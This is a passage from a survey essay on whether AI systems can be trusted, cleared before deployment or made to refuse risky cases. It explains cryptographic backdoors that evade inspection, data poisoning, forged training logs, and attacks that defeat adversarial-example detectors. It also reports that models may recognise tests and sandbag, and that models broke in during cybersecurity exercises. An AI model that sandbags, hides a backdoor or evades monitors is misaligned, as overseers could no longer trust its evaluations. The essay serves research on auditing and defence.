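| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
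| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Even the number of characteristics in NIST's material is open to interpretation. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) counts eight by adding "responsible practice and use".

Both lists allow for conflicts between the qualities. Under accountability, the EU group asks developers to acknowledge and evaluate trade-offs. NIST also accepts that trade-offs are common, and leaves each organisation to balance the qualities to suit its circumstances. Neither list ranks the qualities, so two companies could follow the same one and build very different systems.

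Conflicts can also arise within a single item, such as fairness. Jacovi and colleagues note that fairness has several formal measures and that no system can satisfy them all. Suppose 20% of loan applicants in one group would default and 10% in another. A model that predicted perfectly who would default would make no errors in either group, but it would reject twice as large a share of the first. To equalise the rejection rates, the bank would have to reject applicants who would repay or lend to applicants who would default.

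One defence is that no ranking could suit every use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that explanations are critical for a medical model in intensive care but matter less for a spam filter. Jacovi and colleagues would treat each requirement as a separate contract with its own evidence. Bosch and colleagues likewise refuse to combine their eight dimensions of trustworthiness into one score. They propose instead that the authority an organisation gives AI should match its testing, data controls, containment and human oversight. Their interviews are consistent with this hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

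These replies make the lists more useful, but somebody still has to decide what each system needs. A regulator could avoid ranking the qualities by setting a minimum for each one, if some system can meet them all at once. Experiments can partly answer whether a system can be accurate, private and robust at the same time.

### Whether a machine can deserve trust

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) object that the lists don't explain why one quality belongs and another does not, and that they may describe reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI. Many philosophers think being trustworthy differs from being reliable. According to Annette Baier, a trustworthy person keeps commitments out of goodwill towards whoever trusts them, and only trust can be betrayed, while we are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails.

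Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, distinguishes reliance from trust with the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on the employer's behaviour, but if they know the reason for it, they do not trust the employer. Ryan argues that AI cannot be trustworthy either, because it feels no goodwill and nobody can hold it morally responsible. People can only predict what it will do from its past behaviour, which Ryan calls reliance. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy can divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

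Simion and Kelp reply that trustworthiness does not require a humanlike psychology. On their account, anything is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, and others come from the benefits that explain why people keep making machines of that type. When the two conflict, the second kind takes priority. So if a tool for diagnosing cancer cannot recognise simple tumours because its designer left them out, it works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because people keep making such tools to find tumours.

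This gives the lists the rationale they lacked, because a quality now belongs on the list for a given system if the system needs it to fulfil its function. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system should explain its decisions so that rejected applicants can improve their scores, but a complicated diagnostic system need not explain itself to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

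This account runs into difficulty when a system's function is itself bad. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends beyond cases like cancer diagnosis. He gives the counterexample of YouTube's recommender system, which could be excellent at its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as somebody can be a trustworthy gang member. They say that moral norms govern how people use the system. Their reply is consistent, but it means a system can be trustworthy in their sense even when nobody should use it.

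Kelp and Simion also dispute that machines can only disappoint us. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You may come to expect the sandwiches, but the colleague doesn't owe them to you. An obligation supports a different kind of expectation, and Kelp and Simion think a machine's function creates such an obligation. A track record alone supports only the first kind of expectation. If the insurer merely observes that its model has been right about 94% of past applicants, it hasn't promised the next applicant anything.

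Someone still has to be held responsible when a promise is broken, and a machine cannot pay compensation. Song (2023) argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that the technology has to be reliable, while the people and institutions around it have to be trustworthy. Ryan would also allow trust in a company and its staff, and insists that developers remain responsible even when a learned system behaves in ways they did not intend.

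## Can a model be cleared before deployment?

Suppose the insurer buys its risk model from a contractor and has to decide whether to start using it. Under the security and formal views, the insurer first needs positive evidence that the model meets its policy. Under the reliability view, good results on representative test cases may be enough, provided someone keeps monitoring the results afterwards. Advocates of the systems view expect both kinds of evidence to have gaps, so they would restrict what the model can do even if it performs well. Part of this disagreement is factual and concerns how much a buyer can learn about a model by examining it, its data or the record of its training.

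### Measuring how much the tests have covered

Software testers often check how much of a program their tests have run. If a program has a special rule for applicants over 100 and no test includes such an applicant, a coverage tool will report the rule as untested. A neural network has no separate rule for these applicants, and it runs nearly all of its code on every record. The numbers it computes internally differ from record to record, but code coverage doesn't measure them.

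In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If the tests activate 700 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 70%, and the testers look for inputs that activate the other 300. DeepXplore searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made several models for the same task disagree, so nobody had to label the inputs by hand. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving model steered into a guard rail after the researchers slightly darkened the picture of the road.

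But full neuron coverage is easy to reach without testing much. If one input activates half the neurons and another activates the other half, two inputs give 100% coverage. Yet 1,000 neurons can be on or off in up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, and a fault may depend on a particular one. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that tests generated to raise coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others. DeepXplore found real errors, but high coverage is not evidence that few remain.

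### Checking a model on new customers

The contractor reports an accuracy of 94% on its test set. The insurer's applicants may differ from the people in that set, and the insurer will not know for years which of them fell ill. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a check for this situation that needs no correct labels for the new data. Papernot is one of the co-authors. The check works like this:

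1. For each record, the filter computes twelve signals from the model's output, such as the highest softmax probability and the gap between the top two scores.
2. On a separate set of labelled examples, it fits a simple formula (a logistic regression) that turns the signals into a probability that the model's answer is right.
3. It applies the formula to the test set and to the insurer's records. The average probability on each set is an estimate of the model's accuracy there.
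4. It runs a *non-inferiority test*, which starts from the assumption that accuracy on the new data is lower by more than a margin m. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

The last step is a fail-safe default, since too little data leads to a refusal. The test compares the two estimates using

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_{\text{user}} - \hat\mu_{\text{test}} + m}{\text{standard error}}$$

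and approves the model if t exceeds about 1.64, which corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model whose accuracy falls short by exactly the margin.

Suppose the insurer allows a margin of three percentage points, and the estimates are 94% on the test set and 92.5% on its own applicants. If both sets have 2,000 records and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.47 points. Then t is 1.5/0.47, or about 3.2, and the filter approves. With only 100 applicants, the standard error grows to about 1.5 points and t falls to about 1, so the filter returns "inconclusive" for the same estimates.

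Pouget and colleagues tried the filter on satellite photographs, microscope images of cells and online comments, with a margin of zero. They ran nearly 29,000 trials on the satellite photographs. The model's true accuracy was more than three points lower on the new data in about 8,400 of these trials, and the filter approved none of them. It wrongly approved some models when the drop was smaller, and it sometimes refused models that were slightly better on the new data. The trials are not fully independent, because they reuse three trained models and 46 batches of photographs in different combinations.

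The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimates in step 3 are accurate, but the labelled examples in step 2 come from the contractor's population, not the insurer's. Suppose the formula overestimates accuracy on the insurer's applicants by four points. The true accuracy is then 88.5%, a drop of 5.5 points, but the filter still approves the model. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a few labelled records from the user, measuring the overestimate and subtracting it from the margin. Here the margin would fall to minus one point, and the filter would no longer approve the model. But an accuracy measured on 100 records has a standard error of about three points, as large as the original margin. The experiments did not use this correction, so their results are encouraging but do not demonstrate the guarantee.

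The filter also assumes that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. If a new treatment halves the cancer risk of people with a certain diagnosis, their records look the same as before, so the filter can't detect the change. It estimates average accuracy, so a few nearsighted applicants would hardly change the estimate. Most important for a buyer, it assumes that everyone is honest, but a model with a backdoor can produce normal signals on ordinary records.

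### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A dishonest contractor therefore doesn't have to rely on the insurer overlooking a backdoor.

One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge one in a realistic time. The contractor adds a routine to the model that reads certain unimportant digits of each record as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the contractor wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The contractor can put a valid signature into any record by changing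 it slightly. The insurer would have to forge a signature to see any abnormal behavior by sending queries. If that takes $2^{128}$ attempts, a tester who makes a billion a second needs about $10^{22}$ years.

An inspector who opened the model might notice the signature check. For some simple kinds of network, the paper shows how to hide the backdoor even from an inspector who has the whole model and its training data. These networks contain a layer of random numbers that training does not change. The contractor draws these numbers from a subtly skewed distribution and does everything else honestly. To distinguish them from properly drawn numbers, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

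Such backdoors are also a problem for the formal view. A backdoored network can have an adversarial example near every input even though no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust network. An efficient verifier that never certifies the backdoored network can therefore almost never certify the robust one.

The theorem applies only when an attacker controls training, and the proof for inspectors with full access does not cover the large networks behind modern language models. The theorem does not show that existing models contain backdoors, or that all backdoors are hard to find. It also does not establish whether a buyer could remove a backdoor without finding it.

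Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible. As a simplified example, suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 and return the remainder after division by 101, but it has a backdoor at the input 17. To get the answer for 17 without asking about it directly, the buyer picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 57 (17 + 40) and 40. The answers are 70 and 19, and their difference, 51, is the correct answer for 17. Each query is a random number, so it will probably miss the trigger. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The method works because the correct answers follow a rule with a known structure. The paper's guarantees require the true labels to lie close to functions of particular mathematical types, and the insurer has no reason to believe that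 cancer risk meets this condition.

Further training is a less reliable remedy. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately built backdoors into language models, and the usual safety training failed to remove them. Training against attacks taught some of the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to notice.

### A few hundred documents

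Outsiders who can only slip documents into the training data have much less power than the contractor, and the theorem does not guarantee that their backdoors will stay hidden. However, they may need fewer documents than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many had expected an attacker to need a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

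Spot checks of the data are less useful when a few hundred poisoned documents can create a backdoor. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and an inspector reads 100,000 at random, the inspector has about a 22% chance of reading a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it. The main backdoor in the experiments only made a model produce gibberish, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. More complicated misbehaviour might take more documents, or the result might not hold for larger models. Still, a developer cannot assume that a huge data set makes a few poisoned documents harmless.

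### Asking for a record of training

Since a finished model can have hidden problems, the insurer might ask the contractor to prove how it made the model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini, Papernot and colleagues proposed that the trainer save the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used in between. The insurer could then pick some of the intervals, repeat the training and check that the result matches the next saved version. The method was designed to prove who had trained a model, but the record could also help trace poisoned data.

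Different computers round numbers differently, so the buyer has to allow a small mismatch, which attackers can exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) created false records that passed the check and took less computation than real training. Several of the original researchers then joined Fang and others in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which described further attacks. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theoretical understanding of how neural networks train.

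A training log can also look valid but list the wrong data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that different batches of examples can change a model's parameters in almost the same way. A contractor could therefore train on a certain record and then produce a log that omits it but still matches the model's parameters to within the tolerance.

Cryptographic proofs of training do not need this tolerance. The trainer commits to the data, so that it cannot swap them later, and then produces a short proof that running a stated procedure on the data produces the model. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the data. *Kaizen* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) did this for a network with 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 examples. At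 that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. If the proof also covered how the trainer drew its random numbers, it would rule out the skewed numbers in the hidden backdoor. It would not show that the data were clean, because correct training on poisoned records also produces a valid proof.

If somebody later identifies the poisoned records, the owner can remove their effects by retraining without them, but this takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) proposed a faster method called SISA. The owner splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. With 100,000 records in 20 equal parts, removing one record means retraining a single model on at most 5,000 records. The owner also saves copies of each model as more data are added during training, so retraining can start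 from the last copy made before the bad record was added. Compared with retraining from scratch, SISA was about 4.6 times as fast on shopping records and 2.5 times as fast on images of house numbers. If an attacker scattered 250 bad records at random, however, each of the 20 parts would contain about a dozen, so the owner would have to retrain every model and would lose the speed advantage. Splitting the data can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from fewer examples.

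### Outside reviews of the most capable models

The developers of the most capable AI models usually train them themselves, so they worry less about a dishonest contractor than about whether training has produced harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment is low. The argument is probabilistic, with claims that strong hidden capabilities are "unlikely" and that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

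METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

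If a model is cleared because its capabilities are limited, every stronger model has to be assessed again. Such a clearance also depends on tests that measure what a model can do when it tries. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform on them. Software does not usually recognise a test and change its behaviour, although Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do so. For a model that can do this, a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be for the insurer's classifier.

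The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for a November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid helping others go faster. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

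Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find a break-in that its first search had missed. That search, for break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missed break-in, which dated from January and was the earliest, while assembling material for METR. The break-ins all happened during tests, which raises doubt about when a model should be cleared, because a company's own staff and test environments are exposed to a model long before the public is. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured assessing a company periodically over assessing each model at release.

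OpenAI announced a closer form of review on 16 November 2026, with "embedded assessors" from four organisations working inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

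Assessors with access to training records and unreleased versions can investigate causes, which a buyer with only the finished model cannot do. The terms of that access still limit what they can report. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to the arrangement's narrow scope and the lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen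 the arrangement.

### Government access and external auditors

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the framework works in practice as a licensing system, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for some weeks. Government testers may know about threats that a company does not. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Outsiders who don't know the policy or the tests cannot tell what a model has been cleared of, even if the testing is excellent.

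CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

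An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, for instance whether its monitoring covered all the systems it was supposed to. It is harder to check whether the monitoring makes a model safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra's argument fits Papernot's order of work, in which the policy has to come before the evidence that a system complies with it.

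### A trial of the auditors

The theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out an inspection method that could clear any model from any source. Experiments could test whether inspection finds the faults that attackers and careless training actually produce. One team could plant faults in some models and leave others alone, and auditors could try to tell which are which, with the same access and time that they get at a company. If the auditors found the fault in each of 30 tampered models, they could be about 95% confident of missing fewer than one in ten such faults. The untouched models would show how often the auditors raise false alarms.

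In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, but the exercise used only one model, and the researchers did not design the goal to defeat the auditors' particular methods.

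In the harder version, the planting team could study the auditors' methods before planting faults. If auditors still found nearly all the faults, the case for clearing models before release would be much stronger, at least for the kinds of faults tested. If they missed many, developers would have to rely on containment and on proofs about how they trained the model, and reducing the resources those proofs require would become the more urgent problem.

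## Can a system tell which cases to refuse?

Even if inspection cannot show that a model is safe to use, the system around it can withhold individual answers. This fail-safe default needs a signal that is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. The insurer's 90% confidence threshold used the model's own probabilities, and an attacker could get past it by making the scores larger. Researchers have since found signals that work fairly well on inputs that are not designed to fool the model, but attackers have defeated most of these signals.

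### Accuracy and coverage

A selective classifier consists of a model that proposes a label and a function that scores how far to trust that label. If the score reaches a threshold, the system gives the label, and otherwise it declines to answer. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are right. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if labels with higher scores are more likely to be right, raises selective accuracy. The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold.

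Take a model that is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. At 95% coverage the system refuses 50 of them. At best, all 50 are among the model's 100 mistakes, which leaves 900 right answers out of 950, or 94.7%. At 90% coverage, a perfect score would remove every mistake and accuracy would reach 100%. A useless score would refuse people at random, and accuracy would stay at 90% however many it refused. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and c is the coverage, the ideal curve is

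$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between this ideal and a real system's curve the *selective classification gap*. If only 20 of the 50 refused cases would have been mistakes, the system would get 870 of the other 950 right, or 91.6%, and the gap at that coverage would be about 3.2 percentage points.

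They trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise. Two applicants may have identical records although only one of them later falls ill, and no score can tell them apart.
- Approximation error. The model may be too simple to learn the best available rule.
- Ranking error. The score may rate some wrong answers above some right ones, so the system refuses the wrong people.
- Sampling error. The developer sets the threshold and measures the curve on a limited number of examples.
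- Practical faults. Training may stop short of the best parameters, or the new inputs may come from a different source.

The paper states that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms, but this inequality can fail as written. Suppose every applicant has a 40% chance of illness and the model always answers "ill". At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 60 points. By the paper's definitions, the noise term is 40 points and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero. Defining approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible rule fixes this. Here the best rule is to always answer "healthy", which is right 60% of the time, so the approximation error becomes the missing 20 points. The experiments do not depend on this detail.

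### Why rescaling confidence barely helps

Developers often try to calibrate a model's confidence so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one number before softmax turns them into probabilities. This can make the probabilities more accurate, but a selective classifier needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to refuse.

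With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how inputs rank by confidence. With three or more it can, but only for certain combinations of scores, which are rare in practice. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two inputs with scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The model's confidence is 57.6% on the first and 51.2% on the second. Dividing the scores by three changes these to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input now ranks first.

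Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bear this out. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, gives the gap averaged over all levels of coverage, here in percentage points:

| Network | Softmax confidence | After temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
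| ResNet-18 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

For the small network, temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 14.2 points to 0.8 but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels as the model learns, did slightly better. The ensemble did best because it averages five separately trained networks, which tend to disagree about hard images, and this disagreement changes the ranking. However, it takes five times as much computation to train and run. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 helped more than any change of score.

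These results are for inputs from the same source as the training data. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted small photographs with fog, blur and other effects, the average gap rose from 0.4 points on clean images to 10.6 at the heaviest corruption. The models made mistakes with high confidence, so the score was least useful when they made the most mistakes.

Training with differential privacy also makes refusal harder. In one of Rabanser's toy experiments, the training data contained 1,000 points of one class and a single outlier of another. As the privacy guarantee became stronger, the model mislabelled the outlier and grew more confident in the wrong label. Differential privacy hides unusual people, whose cases are often the ones a system should refuse. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained with ε = 3 had to refuse about a third of the inputs to match the accuracy of an ordinary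 model that answered everything. With the stronger guarantee of ε = 1, it had to refuse about half. Choosing which inputs to refuse by how often the model's answer changed during training reduced these shares to 28% and 41%.

### Asking the training data

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for evidence in the training data instead of the model's final scores. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that the network treats alike end up close together. The method checks whether the training examples closest to a new input have the label that the system is about to give:

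1. After training, the developer records every layer's representation of every training example.
2. For a new input, the system finds the k training examples with the closest representations at each layer and collects their labels.
3. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different one. This count is the label's *nonconformity*.
4. It compares the count with those of a calibration set, labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. The share of calibration examples whose own correct label has a count at least as high is the candidate label's *p-value*.
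5. It predicts the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's *credibility*, and the system can refuse if it is too low.

With k = 75 and four layers, an image of a handwritten digit has 300 neighbours. If 30 of them are not sevens, and 600 of 750 calibration images have at least 30 mismatches, the label "7" has a p-value of 80%. Another image might have 250 mismatches even for its best label. If only six calibration images have at least that many, its credibility is 0.8%. The nearsighted applicant's neighbours would probably have mixed labels too, since none of the training records had much to do with poor eyesight.

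In the first tests, the method hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images, and it gave low credibility to images of things the classifier was not trained to recognize. A digit classifier shown pictures of letters had an average softmax confidence of 33% but an average credibility of 6%. A house-number classifier shown photographs of animals and vehicles had averages of 52% and 15%.

People can also inspect an input's neighbours in the training data. A well-known image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The photograph's nearest training images in that class showed basketball players with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours showed tennis players in white on grass. The neighbours help a developer find out which patterns a model has learned, although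 they do not prove what caused the prediction.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

The p-values come from *conformal prediction*, a general method for attaching a guarantee to any classifier. If the calibration examples and the new input are independent draws from one source, each is equally likely to have the highest nonconformity, the second highest, and so on. The new input therefore has about a 5% chance of being among the 5% with the highest nonconformity, so the p-value of its correct label falls below 5% at most about 5% of the time. This holds however poor the network is and whatever the distribution of the data. The exact calculation counts the new input along with the calibration examples, which makes little difference when there are 750 of them.

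A prediction's credibility is never lower than the p-value of the correct label, so a system that refuses whenever credibility is below 5% will refuse at most about 5% of ordinary inputs. This usefully limits false alarms for honest users, but it does not limit how many bad inputs get through, because a wrong label can also have a high p-value.

An attacker breaks the symmetry by searching for an input whose neighbours agree but which gets the wrong label, instead of drawing one from the source. Papernot's 2019 slides give conformal prediction as an example of admission control and note that rejecting outliers is hard when the distribution is unknown. Even without an attacker, the 5% is an average over everybody, so a system could refuse 40% of a small group and 3% of all other applicants and still meet the guarantee.

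### What attackers did to it

Papernot and McDaniel tried three standard attacks designed for ordinary networks. One cut an undefended digit classifier's accuracy to 0.7%, while the nearest-neighbour version still classified 94.4% of the altered images correctly. Under a second attack, the nearest-neighbour version classified only 16.8% correctly, but most of its wrong answers had low credibility.

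They also attacked their own method by altering each image until its first-layer representation resembled that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They argued that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people as well, so the attack had to change the content of the picture to succeed.

A stronger attack weakened this argument. Attackers normally follow derivatives, but these don't help against the neighbours' votes, because a training example either is among the closest 75 or is not. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced this sharp cutoff with a smooth curve and attacked all the layers together. Changes of at most 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on digits from 98.8% to 17.4%, whereas the earlier attack left it at 88.9% under the same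 limit. A few of the altered digits might fool a person too, such as a 4 with its top closed, but far too few to explain the drop.

Credibility still helped somewhat to distinguish the altered images, averaging 66% on clean images and 10% on these altered ones. But credibility varies a great deal among clean images, and Sitawarin and Wagner found no threshold that caught the attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on clean images. An attack with a different constraint raised the average credibility of altered images to 38%. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved the attack and tested it on several related defences, none of which appeared more robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

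Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten other detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. The features that designers thought identified adversarial examples turned out not to be intrinsic to them.

### Detecting an attack is about as hard as resisting it

Many researchers had assumed that noticing an altered input must be easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Call a detector robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every version within radius r. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust within r/2:

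1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search every input within r/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

If an attacker moves an image by at most r/2, and the search moves it by at most another r/2, the input the search finds lies within r of the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be right. The search always finds an input, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it.

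Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for real images, so nobody can run this classifier, but the argument behind it can be used to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to reach 75% on small photographs at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best real classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or the attacks they used to test their detectors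 were too weak.

The theorem alone does not settle which, because a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because existing classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing time. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones. The construction needs no extra data, so building a detector that beats the best classifiers would require a way around that limit. This is a good argument for scepticism, although it depends on what researchers currently know how to do.

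Conversely, a classifier that is robust within r/2 yields a detector that is robust within r. The detector releases an answer only if a verifier proves that no change within r/2 would alter it. One of the networks in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at two brightness levels. Used this way, it would answer at least 66% of clean images correctly, and no attacker who changed those images by up to four levels could get a wrong answer released. However, it might refuse up to a third of clean images and take many minutes to process some of them.

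Tramèr's measure counts the refusal of a clean input as an error, which limits what the theorem implies for fail-safe defaults. The theorem rules out an easy way to be robust and answer nearly everyone. It doesn't prevent an insurer from answering the clearest 40% of applicants and sending the rest to a doctor, since that implies only a classifier with 40% robust accuracy. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, and the usual way of measuring the size of a sticker on a stop sign isn't one. It doesn't cover the nearsighted applicant either, because it applies to slightly altered inputs and this applicant is not an altered version of someone else.

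### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) gives a more hopeful result for a setting where an attacker with full knowledge of the algorithm and unlimited computing power can choose any test inputs. The learner abstains where the training data do not determine the answer.

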